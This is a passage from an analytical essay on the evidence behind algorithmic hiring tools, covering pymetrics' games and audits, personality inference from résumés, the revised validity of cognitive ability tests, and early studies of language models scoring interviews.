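Carl Lejuez and colleagues introduced the balloon task in 2002 as a laboratory measure of risk-taking. In the version that pymetrics describes, each click inflates a cartoon balloon and adds a little money to a temporary account. Players can collect the money at any point, but they lose it if the balloon pops first. There are about 80 balloons, and risk-taking is measured by the number of clicks. People who click more also tend to score higher on questionnaires about impulsivity and sensation seeking, and to take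 more risks in life.

| Game | Laboratory task | Evidence that the inventors cite for the task | What they suggest it means at work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balloons | Balloon Analogue Risk Task | Agrees with questionnaires on impulsivity and with risky behaviour | Suits companies in high-risk, high-pressure situations |
| Money Exchange 2 | Dictator Task: share money with a stranger | People who gave in the game had given more to charity | Puts the company's needs before their own |
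| Money Exchange 1 | Trust Task: send money that a stranger may return | Related to concern for others and to Machiavellianism | Works well in a group |
| Easy or Hard | Effort-Expenditure for Rewards Task | People with less capacity for pleasure choose the hard option less often | Responds to raises and bonuses |
| Digits | Digit Span: repeat a list of numbers | Agrees with other measures of working memory | Remembers instructions |

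The third column rests on psychological research, but the inventors cite no study of employees for the fourth. Some of the interpretations are also flexible. The inventors write that an employer may dislike impulsive applicants because they could make rash decisions, or may like them because they could act quickly and think creatively.

pymetrics has a good reply to this. Its models don't use the fourth column. They look for whatever patterns of play distinguish the chosen employees, so a model could work even if the balloon game had nothing to do with risk. In that case, though, the laboratory research supports the explanation that clients and applicants receive, and not the prediction. The prediction needs its own evidence from each job.

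The inventors tested whether people play the same way twice. They had 33 to 40 undergraduates play most of the games two weeks apart, and most of the correlations between the two sessions were between about 0.55 and 0.8. These figures are imprecise, since with 40 people a correlation of 0.65 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.42 to 0.80. The summary table also omits a weak result for the pattern recognition game (0.55), which appears in the text. Two weeks is also a short gap, because pymetrics stores each applicant's play and reuses it for any other application in the next 330 days, according to Bommasani and colleagues.

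### What the founders and staff have said

Public statements can partly stand in for interviews. Polli and her colleagues have often talked to the press, but mostly about fairness. Axios' *Taming the wild west of AI-based hiring* reports that Polli pointed to the outside audit of the company's tests and said that New York's audit law "could be a big moment for the responsible regulation of this field". Trindel, then at pymetrics, wrote a chapter with Polli and Kate Glazebrook of the hiring firm Applied, in which they explain that compliance experts call a procedure fair if it has neither intentional discrimination nor disparate impact. In a 2023 white paper, pymetrics compares an AI audit to the safety tests of a new car, and promises to remove bias from every algorithm before launch and to check each one frequently afterwards.

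Partners' websites reveal more about the claim itself. Workday Ventures' *pymetrics*, a page on the site of Workday's investment arm, describes the product as assessing applicants on "their inherent cognitive and emotional makeup". Greenhouse's *Pymetrics*, a listing by a maker of recruiting software, refers to "people's inherent characteristics". It also calls pymetrics a "career search marketplace", whereas Wilson and colleagues stress that the product they examined was not a marketplace. The undated listing probably describes an earlier business that recommended careers to job seekers.

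Second-hand accounts need checking even when the speaker is well informed. On a 2023 Quartz podcast, a journalist who had not played the games described one where the player presses the space bar when a circle turns green but not when it turns red. The patent filing describes the same game with the colours reversed. The company may have changed the colours, or the journalist may have misremembered. Either way, the description is close enough to identify the game as the laboratory Go/No-Go task, which measures attention and self-control.

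None of these statements explains who chose the games or what they had been reading at the time.

### The 2020 audit

Christo Wilson and three colleagues at Northeastern University examined the software in the summer of 2020. The university's *Algorithm Audits* web page has the contract, the budget and the agreement in which Wilson promised not to work for a competitor. pymetrics paid the university before seeing the results. The auditors didn't tell the company which tests they planned. They had to give it 30 days to fix any problem before publishing, but it could not stop them from doing so.

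The company gave them the template its data scientists used for building models, and seven completed examples from real clients. One example came with its data. They asked five questions:

1. Does the code apply the four-fifths rule as the company's documents describe? It did, for men and women and for five racial or ethnic groups.
2. Do the models use race or gender as an input? They did not. The company used this information only to test finished models.
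3. Could a client get a biased model approved by supplying misleading data about its employees? The auditors tried to do this and failed.
4. Could a careless or malicious data scientist release a biased model? The software didn't prevent it. The company relied on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist, which the auditors considered reasonable.
5. Does the way the company fills in missing data hide bias? Some groups had more missing data than others, but the model still passed when the auditors filled the gaps by other methods.

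Wilson, Mislove and colleagues audited pymetrics and gave the company a report, *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, which is public except for one redacted section. They concluded that pymetrics had passed the audit.

Wilson's team did not examine whether the games measure human abilities or whether those abilities matter for job performance, because as computer scientists they didn't feel competent to judge. They agreed in advance not to question the four-fifths rule or test combinations of race and gender. They also left out the checks that pymetrics runs on models already in use. Sloane and colleagues cite this audit as an example of one whose scope the developer sets in advance. That is fair, but Wilson's team was open about the scope, and readers can easily find out what the audit covered.

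The auditors saw some evidence on the central claim. pymetrics gave them a confidential presentation of studies that tested the games, and they urged the company to publish it.

### Four million applications

The second outside team, Bommasani and colleagues, studied outcomes instead of code, for 1,746 positions from December 2018 to December 2022. On average, the models recommended 58.2% of the applicants for a position. The team's agreement with pymetrics let the company remove confidential information from the paper but not change its conclusions. It also required the researchers to delete the data when their access ended in December 2025, five months before they published, so checking the results will require the company's permission.

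They had enough information on race to test 772 positions for adverse impact against Black applicants and found it at 82 (10.62%). For Asian applicants, they found it at 47 of 883 (5.32%). These counts are corrected for running hundreds of tests, some of which would show a gap by chance. Without the correction, the counts would have been 136 and 75. Very few positions showed adverse impact by gender.

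Press coverage instead counted how many more applications would have advanced at the rate of the most-selected group. General (2026), in *AI hiring tool disproportionately screened out Asian applicants, study finds*, reported a shortfall of about 29,000 applications from Asian job seekers. The figure for Black applicants was 11,513, which is smaller only because far fewer of them applied. The headline is accurate, but the shortfall was 7.45% of applications from Black job seekers and 3.75% of those from Asian job seekers, so Black applicants were about twice as likely to be affected.

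The researchers also asked whether the same people were rejected again and again. Among people who applied to four positions, about 10% got no recommendation at all. If each position had turned down 41.8% of applicants, the overall average, and the decisions had been independent, the figure would have been much lower:

$$0.418^4 \approx 0.03$$

Reusing each person's game data partly explains this, since similar models will produce similar results from the same data. In 42 cases, positions at different companies shared a model, so a person who applied to both would have got the same score for each. Only 522 people applied to ten positions, and 4% of them, about 21 people, got no recommendation.

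Bommasani and colleagues argue that the pattern is distinctive to algorithmic hiring. They compare it with an experiment in which Patrick Kline and colleagues sent 83,000 invented résumés to 108 large US employers, whose rejections looked independent of one another. The comparison is weaker than it seems, because Kline's team made the résumés about equally appealing. Real applicants vary in quality, and human recruiters would also reject a weak applicant repeatedly. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they had no measure of applicants' quality.

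The same data offer some support for the company's promise that there is a suitable job for everyone. At the researchers' request, pymetrics ran a random sample of applicants through 495 of its models. Even the least successful applicant got a recommendation from 52 of them, though that doesn't mean the applicant would have done well in those jobs.

### How both studies can be right

Wilson and colleagues found that pymetrics tested its models for bias, while Bommasani and colleagues found adverse impact at dozens of positions. When sources conflict like this, the first thing to check is whether they describe the same thing. Wilson and colleagues examined a test that the company ran before launch on a large group of past players, with equal numbers from each race, whereas Bommasani and colleagues examined actual applicants.

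A model can pass the first test and fail the second. Suppose it recommends 70% of quick players and 30% of slow ones. In the company's test group, half of group A and half of group B are quick, so the model recommends 50% of each and the impact ratio is 1. But if 80% of group A and 40% of group B are quick among the applicants for one job, the model recommends 62% of group A and 46% of group B, and the ratio falls to 0.74.

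Real applicants may have differed from the test groups. pymetrics usually set its cut-off at the 50th percentile, which should pass about half of the people used to calculate the percentiles. On average, 58.2% of real applicants passed.

The audit is therefore better evidence of whether pymetrics did the checks it promised before launch, and the later study is better evidence of what happened to applicants. Pymetrics paid for the audit, but it also supplied the later study's data, and the difference in scope matters more here.

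The company promised to keep checking its models after launch. It told Wilson's team that it withdrew and replaced any model that failed with real applicants, but the auditors didn't test this. The failures that Bommasani and colleagues found appear to conflict with the company's account. They might come from models that the company later withdrew, or the company might have missed them by combining positions. Dated reports of its own checks on the 82 positions would show which explanation is right.

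### Eugenics or the laboratory?

In the 2022 matrix, Sloane and colleagues trace the product's assumption to eugenics, the movement to "improve" the population by controlling who had children, because eugenics held that ability is innate. The patent filing instead refers to laboratory research on memory, risk and generosity.

The eugenics reading has more support than the matrix includes. The company's partners advertise "inherent" qualities, and Harver's *pymetrics for Game-Based Assessments*, the current sales page, promises to uncover "natural strengths". The inventors also compare two of their tasks with intelligence tests, relating the N-Back memory game to part of the Wechsler adult intelligence scale and calling Raven's Progressive Matrices similar to their pattern recognition task. Intelligence testing has well-documented ties to eugenics, and the digit span task has a direct one.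 Joseph Jacobs described the task in the journal *Mind* in 1887. In the same volume, Francis Galton, who had coined the word "eugenics" four years earlier, published results from trying it on people with intellectual disabilities.

The case for a laboratory origin is that it accounts for all 17 tasks, while intelligence testing accounts for only a few. Nobody has linked the balloon task or the money games to Galton. Psychologists can also use the same tasks as intelligence testers without sharing their beliefs, since counting how many digits a person remembers requires no view on heredity. None of the inventors' 17 task descriptions mentions heredity, and the inventors note that digit span is lower in older people, which hardly suggests a fixed quality. The product needs a person's play to stay much the same for 330 days, but this could be true of a skill learned at school, so the ability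 doesn't have to be innate.

The racial gaps that Bommasani and colleagues found don't show which of the two readings is right, because résumé screening can also produce such gaps and a tool with eugenic origins could in principle have none.

On the present evidence, the games came from laboratory research, and the eugenics entry is too broad and fits the advertising better than the games. A more accurate entry would state separately that the games come from cognitive psychology and behavioural economics, that a few of them are also related to intelligence tests, and that the talk of inherent qualities has no documented source. Even so, Sloane and colleagues could be right about the belief behind the product, since people can absorb an old idea without reading the original texts.

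A researcher could decide this from the founders' notes on which tasks they considered and why, the references they supplied with the patent application, and the first drafts of the sales copy. If these records cite work on inherited ability, the matrix entry would be much stronger. If the word "inherent" first appears in a marketing writer's draft, we would learn little from it about the design.

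### Inside the company, and after the sale

In interviews, Polli and Julie Yoo could explain how a list of 17 tasks became a core set of 12 games, and why pymetrics stopped comparing good employees with weaker ones in its models. The company's data scientists could explain more recent choices. The completed checklists would be especially useful, because data scientists had to justify in writing any significant departure from the standard method.

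Fieldwork would be most valuable at the meetings between the company's job analysts and its clients. If pymetrics could not build a model that was both accurate enough and fair enough, the analyst might work with the client on new criteria for choosing the employees to copy, so a failed bias test could change the definition of a good employee. An observer could record the old definition, who proposed the new one, and whether anyone thought the new one described the job less well. A recruiter at the client could explain what a recommendation meant in practice. Bommasani and colleagues assume that employers rarely looked at people who were not recommended. This agrees with what one analyst at a client told Li and colleagues about the bottom tier, but it is only one person's account.

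The people who could answer these questions may be harder to find now that pymetrics has been sold. Harver, another vendor of hiring tests, bought it in August 2022, according to MergerLinks' *Rubicon Technology Partners-backed Harver completed the acquisition of pymetrics* (2022). Harver still sells the games under the pymetrics name and says that the games, the methods for validating them and candidates' results "carried over intact". It now sells them alongside tests of skills and culture fit, with more than 900 ready-made job profiles. It isn't clear whether every new client still gets a model trained on its own employees. If some use a ready-made profile, the claim has changed again, from "plays like your best people" to "plays like people who do this kind of job". Bommasani and colleagues' data end four months after the sale, so they contain almost nothing about the product under Harver.

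| Source | What it establishes | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| *Systems and Methods for Data-Driven Identification of Talent* | Which laboratory tasks the games adapt; the original method | Whether customers bought that version; performance after hiring |
| Founders' and partners' statements | How the company presented its claim, including "inherent" qualities | Who chose the games and the wording |
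| Wilson and colleagues | In 2020 the company tested its models for bias before launch | Whether the games predict performance; results for real applicants |
| Bommasani and colleagues | Adverse impact at some positions; repeated rejection of the same people | Job performance; employers' final decisions |
| Sloane and colleagues | A resemblance to the idea of innate ability | A person or text that connects the two |
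| Harver | The games are still on sale | How Harver builds and checks its models |
| Interviews and fieldwork, still to be done | Could explain the choice of games and of model employees | Access to current and former staff |

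## What a claim's history shows about whether the tool works

Suppose a researcher found a letter in which the designers of the pymetrics games said they had taken the idea from a eugenics textbook. The letter would embarrass the company, but it would not change how well the games predict job performance. Philosophers use the term "genetic fallacy" for judging a claim true or false only by where it came from.

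Critics of hiring tools have a particular reason not to treat a test's bad origin as proof that it doesn't work. Francis Galton worked out the idea of correlation in the 1880s, and Karl Pearson, who later held a chair of eugenics in London, developed the coefficient that psychologists use to report predictive validity. A critic who demands a validity study from a vendor is asking for a statistic that eugenicists invented. Rejecting tests because of their origins would also mean rejecting these studies, which provide the best evidence against a test.

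A claim with respectable origins can still be wrong. For decades the standard figure for how well cognitive ability tests predict job performance came from a US government testing programme. In 2022 some of the best-known researchers in the field concluded that it was far too high.

### What a buyer can learn from the past

The history of a claim still affects how much evidence a buyer should ask for. Suppose a tool rests on an idea that has failed whenever anyone checked it, so a buyer gives it a 10% chance of working. Another tool adapts a well-tested method and gets 50%. Each then passes one validation study, of a kind that working tools pass 80% of the time and useless ones pass 5% of the time by luck. The chance that the tool works rises to:

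$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.8}{0.1 \times 0.8 + 0.9 \times 0.05} \approx 0.64 \qquad \frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.05} \approx 0.94$$

After a second independent success, the figures are about 97% and 99.6%, and the difference in origins hardly matters. These numbers are invented, but the pattern is general. A claim's history matters most when nobody has done the studies, which is usually the case for someone reading a vendor's website.

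A claim's origin lowers the initial estimate of how likely the tool is to work only if it is evidence about the idea's reliability. A long record of failed predictions is such evidence, but the politics of the person who first had the idea may not be.

A claim's history can also suggest what to test. Once someone has documented that a product assumes a stable personality, an auditor can check whether its scores stay the same in conditions where they should. The records may show that the evidence for a test came from a different setting, such as career counselling, or that nobody collected any. They also preserve old objections. In 1965 Robert Guion and Richard Gottier reviewed the research on personality tests in hiring and found it "difficult to advocate, with a clear conscience" using them for most employment decisions. A researcher who finds such an objection still has to check whether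 anyone answered it. Work on the Big Five traits in the 1990s partly answered this one by persuading many psychologists that some personality measures have modest predictive value.

### From Marston's emotions to a résumé scanner

Humantic AI and Crystal sell software that infers an applicant's personality from a résumé or a LinkedIn profile. Both score applicants on DiSC, a scheme whose letters now stand for Dominance, Influence, Steadiness and Conscientiousness.

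The scheme goes back to the American psychologist William Moulton Marston. In *Emotions of Normal People* (1928), he proposed four "primary emotions", which depend on whether people feel their surroundings are hostile or friendly and whether they feel stronger or weaker than those surroundings. In hostile surroundings, people who feel stronger respond with dominance, and those who feel weaker respond with compliance. In friendly surroundings, people who feel stronger respond with inducement, and those who feel weaker respond with submission.

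The industrial psychologist Walter Clarke, not Marston, turned the theory into a test for employers. Clarke's test, from the 1950s, was a list of adjectives from which people picked the ones that described them. In the 1970s John Geier developed the questionnaire behind the modern DiSC. Along the way inducement became Influence, submission became Steadiness and compliance became Conscientiousness. As with the Humm-Wadsworth scale, the new names are easier to sell. Humantic calls the last trait "Calculativeness", perhaps because it also reports the Big Five, which has its own Conscientiousness trait.

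This history shows that the software depends on four separate claims, though it doesn't show that DiSC is false. Marston's theory has to describe real differences between people, a questionnaire has to capture them, the differences have to matter at work, and a program has to be able to recover them from a résumé that the applicant wrote for another purpose. Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others. The DiSC website says that its scores are "not recommended for pre-employment screening".

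### Testing whether the scores hold still

In the 2022 matrix, Sloane and colleagues described the assumption behind Humantic as the idea that personality is stable over time and predicts performance. Rhea, Markey and colleagues, including Sloane, turned the stability part into an experiment in *An External Stability Audit Framework to Test the Validity of Personality Prediction* (2022).

They examined what the vendors took for granted and left aside whether personality is stable, which psychologists dispute. Both products let an employer rank one applicant's résumé against another's LinkedIn profile, so the vendors assume that the two sources give comparable scores. Saving a résumé as a PDF rather than as plain text should not change the score either.

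The team recruited 94 graduate students in computing, engineering and data science at New York University. Of these, 89 supplied résumés and 92 LinkedIn profiles. The researchers bought ordinary subscriptions for about $3,000 in total and ran the tests between November 2020 and September 2021. They scored each person more than once, changing one thing at a time as far as they could, and measured how closely the two sets of scores agreed on the applicants' order. A standard textbook on psychological measurement sets 0.90 as the "bare minimum" for tests used to make decisions about individuals, and recommends 0.95.

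| What changed | Crystal: correlation, lowest and highest trait | Humantic: correlation, lowest and highest trait |
|---|---|---|
| Only the résumé's file format | 0.82 to 0.92 | 0.98 to 1.00 |
| LinkedIn profile instead of résumé | 0.23 to 0.53 | 0.18 to 0.71 |
| A LinkedIn link added to the résumé | Not tested | 0.08 to 0.69 |
| The same résumé, a month later | Identical scores | 0.96 to 1.00 |
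| The person's LinkedIn profile, 7 to 10 months later | 0.53 to 0.87 | 0.23 to 0.77 |

Crystal's file-format result is the easiest to interpret because both versions of each résumé contained the same words. Some people's Steadiness score was around 30 for the plain-text version and around 60 for the PDF, while others scored higher on the plain-text version.

The change of source had a larger effect. If two applicants' true scores followed a bell curve, a correlation of 0.23 would mean that their résumés and LinkedIn profiles put them in the same order only about 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Humantic's figures for this comparison probably overstate its consistency, since 57 of the 84 résumés contained a LinkedIn link, and the software seemed to follow such links and score the profile instead. For the 27 résumés without a link, the correlations ran from −0.31 to 0.30. With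 so few people, these are all compatible with no relationship, but none is compatible with 0.90.

The researchers submitted documents that were blank except for an email address, and found that if Humantic had previously processed that address alongside a LinkedIn link, it returned the personality result for that LinkedIn profile. In one case it attached a participant's profile to the email address of somebody the participant had listed as a reference. When the team submitted a résumé containing the words "sneaky" and "adversarial", the score for the LinkedIn profile linked to it also changed.

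Rhea and colleagues conclude that neither product is a valid instrument for high-stakes decisions. By the textbook standard, that is right. It does not follow that the scores predict nothing. In classical test theory, the usual framework for psychological tests, a score's correlation with anything else can't exceed the square root of its reliability, meaning its correlation with an equally good second measurement. For Crystal's Dominance score across the two sources, that limit is:

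$$\sqrt{0.23} \approx 0.48$$

This is more than most selection tests achieve, so the instability alone doesn't rule out some predictive value. But the vendors had published no evidence of it. Humantic reported accuracy "between 80-100%" and Crystal reported 80%, but neither said how it had measured this.

A vendor could also object to the sample. The students had similar educations and ambitions, and correlations tend to be lower among people who resemble one another. Rhea and colleagues reply that such people are the ones who compete for the same job. The vendor has a better case on the last row of the table, because people edit their LinkedIn profiles over eight months and the software may have been responding to real changes, but this would not explain the differences between file formats.

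Psychologists routinely measure scores twice, so that step did not require knowing about Marston. Studying the products' assumptions helped in choosing what to vary. Textbooks discuss the time between two sittings of a test, but not whether an employer may compare a score from a PDF with one from a social media page.

The results come from the versions on sale in 2020 and 2021, so they can't establish how either product behaves now. Humantic realised within a week that somebody was auditing it and offered to collaborate, but the researchers declined. The researchers have published their software, so a buyer with a few dozen willing employees could repeat the main comparisons on the current products before signing a contract.

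### How 0.28 became 0.51

Schmidt and Hunter's 1998 review of selection methods gave cognitive ability tests a predictive validity of 0.51. This is one of the best-known numbers in personnel psychology, and anybody who sells a reasoning test or a memory game has a commercial interest in it. In 2022, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues lowered the figure to 0.31 in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, mostly by tracing the old number back to its source.

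The source was the General Aptitude Test Battery, which US employment offices used to advise people looking for work. Over several decades the US Employment Service ran more than 700 studies that compared workers' scores with their supervisors' ratings. John Hunter analysed 515 of them in 1983, and the 1998 review took its figure from the jobs of medium complexity. The average correlation in those studies was 0.28, and two corrections raised it to 0.51.

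Hunter's first correction dealt with the ratings. Two supervisors who rate the same worker often disagree, and this noise hides part of the relationship between ability and performance. Hunter assumed that ratings have a reliability of 0.60:

$$\frac{0.28}{\sqrt{0.60}} \approx 0.36$$

The other correction was for restriction of range, the effect that also made the assessors' verdicts at MultiCo hard to interpret. The studies could include only people who had a job, so if employers had already turned away the low scorers, the correlation would be too low. To correct for this, a researcher needs the ratio $U$ of the spread of scores among applicants to the spread among workers. Hunter used 1.5:

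$$\frac{1.5 \times 0.36}{\sqrt{1 + 0.36^2 \times (1.5^2 - 1)}} \approx 0.50$$

With less rounding, Hunter got 0.51. The formula is sound, so the result depends on whether the 1.5 is right. Hunter had no data on applicants, so he combined workers from all the jobs studied and treated the spread of their scores as the spread among applicants for each job. This implies that the typical employer's staff had only 67% of the spread of its applicants.

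Sackett and colleagues argue that this is close to impossible, because the employers had never seen the scores. They had chosen people in other ways, such as interviews, and this narrows the range of test scores only as far as the other method happens to agree with the test. Suppose an employer hires the top 30% of applicants on an interview that has a correlation of 0.5 with the test. The spread of interview scores falls to about 0.51 of what it was, but the spread of test scores falls only to:

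$$\sqrt{1 - 0.5^2 \times (1 - 0.51^2)} \approx 0.90$$

Correcting for that would raise 0.36 to about 0.39. For the workers' spread to be as low as 0.67, an employer would have had to hire only the top tenth of applicants, chosen by a method that correlated at about 0.8 with a test the employer wasn't using. Nearly all the employers in the programme would have had to do something similar. In a later set of 264 studies from the same programme, the workers' spread was 0.94.

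Sackett and colleagues therefore drop the range correction for these studies. Dropping it accounts for the fall from 0.51 to 0.36, three-quarters of the total fall. The rest comes from including jobs of every complexity and adding newer American studies and two European reviews. In *A reply to commentaries on revisiting the design of selection systems*, they still call the correction sound in principle when the information on applicants exists.

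#### An objection from 1989

A National Academy of Sciences committee doubted the 1.5 before Sackett and colleagues did. In its 1989 review of the programme, the committee was sceptical of using the whole workforce in place of the applicants for a particular job. The 1998 review still used Hunter's figure. Sackett and colleagues admit that they used the faulty methods in their own research and taught them to students. *Is Cognitive Ability the Best Predictor of Job Performance*, an article from SIOP, the field's US professional society, quotes Sackett calling the 2022 paper a "course correction".

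Other specialists think that the course was right. Cucina and Hayes (2023), in *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring*, point out that the 1989 objection was public and that Schmidt and others had discussed it. They make three main arguments:

- The test battery was for advising job seekers, who could have gone into almost any job, so the whole workforce was a reasonable comparison for that purpose.
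- An earlier review found similar raw correlations in studies of applicants (0.23) and of existing workers (0.21). If the range were much narrower in one kind of study, its correlations should be lower.
- Supervisors' ratings are a poor measure of performance. In one set of studies, ability had a correlation of 0.27 with ratings and 0.49 with hands-on tests of the work, after a correction for unreliable measurement but none for range.

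The last argument seems the strongest, but it addresses a different question. It gives a good reason to think that ability tests are better at predicting whether people can do the tasks than a validity of 0.31 implies. It doesn't justify the 1.5, which Cucina and Hayes acknowledge nobody has a solid explanation for. They also accept that validity may be lower for an ordinary employer who uses supervisors' ratings.

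Oh, Le and Roth (2023) challenged the decision not to correct studies of existing workers in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*. Most of these critics then co-wrote *In defence of cognitive ability testing* (Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues, 2025), which argues that employers should keep using the tests. The 2022 figure is the better estimate of how well the tests predict supervisors' ratings, but researchers have not agreed on it.

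#### What the lower figure means

The tests' share of the variation in performance falls from about 26% ($0.51^2$) to about 10% ($0.31^2$). Cucina and Hayes mention a lower correlation of 0.23 from a 2023 article by Sackett's team, which would put the share at about 5%.

Squaring the validities makes the drop look larger than its practical effect for an employer. If scores and performance both follow a bell curve, a person with an above-average score has a 67% chance of being an above-average worker at a validity of 0.51, and a 60% chance at 0.31. Sackett and colleagues still consider the tests useful, but now rank them below structured interviews, in which every candidate answers the same job-related questions.

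A vendor that cites the 0.51 figure to support a game sold as a measure of cognitive ability is relying on different, older tests, taken mostly by people in mid-20th-century jobs, and on an assumption about applicants whom nobody measured. The revised figure also comes from those older tests, so the vendor still has to show separately that its game measures the same thing.

The claim's history led Sackett and colleagues to the weak step, but they needed algebra and a later set of data to show that the step was wrong. A researcher who had found only the 1989 objection would have known that somebody doubted the 1.5, but not whether the doubt was justified.

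### Language models that score interviews

Structured interviews are now the best-supported hiring method on Sackett and colleagues' list, and employers can have a language model score the answers. The evidence for structured interviews doesn't show that the model's scores are valid, because it comes from studies that used human interviewers. Most of the new research tests something more basic, whether the models give consistent scores.

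*Scale Collapse, Model Disagreement, and False Precision* (posted in July 2026) reports 4,600 ratings of ten interview answers by nine models from three companies, on a five-point scale from "No Hire" to "Strong Hire". The models never chose "No Hire", and 77% of the ratings were "Leaning Hire". The paper also reports how far each model's ratings reflected differences between the answers rather than variation between runs. On this measure, where 1 is perfect, scores ranged from 0.16 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.85 for GPT-5.4 Pro. Two versions of GPT-5.4 ranked the answers quite differently, with a rank correlation of 0.25.

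An employer who updates its model may therefore change how interview answers are rated without noticing. But the study's 4,600 ratings cover only ten answers, so its evidence is weaker than the number of ratings suggests. With ten answers, a correlation of 0.25 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.45 to 0.76. The answers came from a popular collection of interview advice, so they were probably all fairly good, which is restriction of range again. A careful human might also have rated most of them "Leaning Hire", but the study had no human ratings for comparison. The prompt also gave the models no scoring guide, which a structured interview would have.

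Alsayed (2026), in *When AI Should Not Decide*, used far more material, but a language model wrote all of it. It consisted of 540 interview answers for jobs in software, customer support and operations. Some showed the relevant skill, some showed bad practice, and some left out what an assessor would need to know. These omissions matter in real interviews because an applicant who doesn't mention a skill may still have it. Alsayed compared several ways of letting a model recommend an applicant, reject the applicant or defer the decision.

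On the 216 answers kept for the final test, a simple scoring method decided 154 and disagreed with the reference answer on three. A method that classified the evidence for each criterion decided 200 and disagreed on nine. With two safeguards added, a check on the model's quotations and a requirement that it give the same verdict when the answer was reworded, this second method decided 184 and disagreed on seven. The rewording check withheld 11 decisions, ten of which had agreed with the reference, so it improved accuracy little for the number of decisions lost. An AI system helped to produce the reference answers, so agreement with them is not evidence that anyone would do the job well.

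Research with real people is smaller or covers older technology. In *The Construct Validity of Automated Written Interview Competency Assessments*, a language model scored the written answers of 117 people for collaboration, communication, leadership and critical thinking. The four scores were substantially correlated. Good leaders may also tend to be good collaborators, or all four scores may mostly reflect fluent writing. In *Automating Personality-Based Employment Interviews*, a chatbot held the interviews, and adding language models' scores to people's own descriptions of their personality somewhat improved predictions of work-related outcomes. Short answers made the scores less accurate.

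The best figure for performance at work comes from a 2024 article, *Psychometric properties of automated video interview competency assessments*, which reports a correlation of 0.24 across five organisations. It concerns purpose-built scoring models, not the general language models that recruiters now use. The 0.24 is uncorrected, so it is fair to compare it with the raw 0.28 for structured interviews that Sackett and colleagues cite, or with the raw 0.21 to 0.25 for the government's aptitude battery. Comparing it with the famous 0.51 would make it look unfairly poor, because that figure had been corrected twice.

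Results for résumés are similar. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) tested models on pairs of résumés in which one candidate was better qualified by design. Most models chose correctly over 95% of the time when the difference was large, but many fell below 90% when it was small, which is when an employer most needs help. Larger and newer models did better. This is good evidence that the models can apply a list of requirements, but it doesn't show whether the requirements are the right ones.

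Zhao and Wei (2026), in *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, propose matching each kind of test to the strongest claim it can support. By that standard, the 2026 studies of language models support claims about consistency and following instructions. A vendor who says such a model finds the best future employees needs data on what those employees went on to do.

### Does validation settle the matter?

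Many personnel psychologists would say that a buyer needs only this last kind of data. In their view, if a test predicts performance among real applicants, and does so equally well for different groups, its origins matter only to historians. This approach has worked well in the past. Validation studies exposed the weakness of personality tests in the 1960s, and a re-examination of validation studies lowered the 0.51. Judging tools this way is also fair to vendors, who can run a validation study but can't change the origins of an idea from 1928.

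Sloane and colleagues want an auditor to ask where a construct came from, test the tool, and then look at the construct again in light of the result. They accept that the construct may turn out to be sound and necessary for the job. They object to auditors who only test the tool, because such auditors take the construct at face value. Checking only whether a tool measures "culture fit" accurately, for example, assumes that culture fit exists and that an employer may select for it.

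Aizenberg and colleagues describe how psychologists have often defined a quality by the test that measures it, so that "teamwork" comes to mean whatever the teamwork test scores. Nobody can then show that the test measures teamwork badly.

The audit of Humantic and Crystal gives some support to each side. Rhea and colleagues deliberately left open whether personality is a meaningful construct, and the products still failed an ordinary reliability check, which required no knowledge of Marston. But if the scores had been perfectly stable, a buyer would have had consistent measurements on a scheme that its own publisher advises against using to screen applicants. Even a brief look at the scheme's history would have revealed this problem, which a stability study would not detect.

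The dispute over cognitive ability tests is a bigger problem for the view that validation is enough. It began over a correction and is now about what counts as good performance. Cucina and Hayes, who defend the tests, ask what supervisors' ratings measure, just as Sloane and colleagues ask what hiring tools measure. A validation study can't answer Cucina and Hayes's question, because it has to assume that the outcome it uses, such as those ratings, is a good measure of performance.

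The assumption does most harm when the same managers pick the model employees and rate the new ones, because any cultural matching of the kind Rivera described would then raise the correlation. More data of the same kind would make the result more precise but would not remove this bias. A researcher who has traced the claim will know that the same managers made both judgments, and can ask for an outcome they did not judge, such as a hands-on test of the work.
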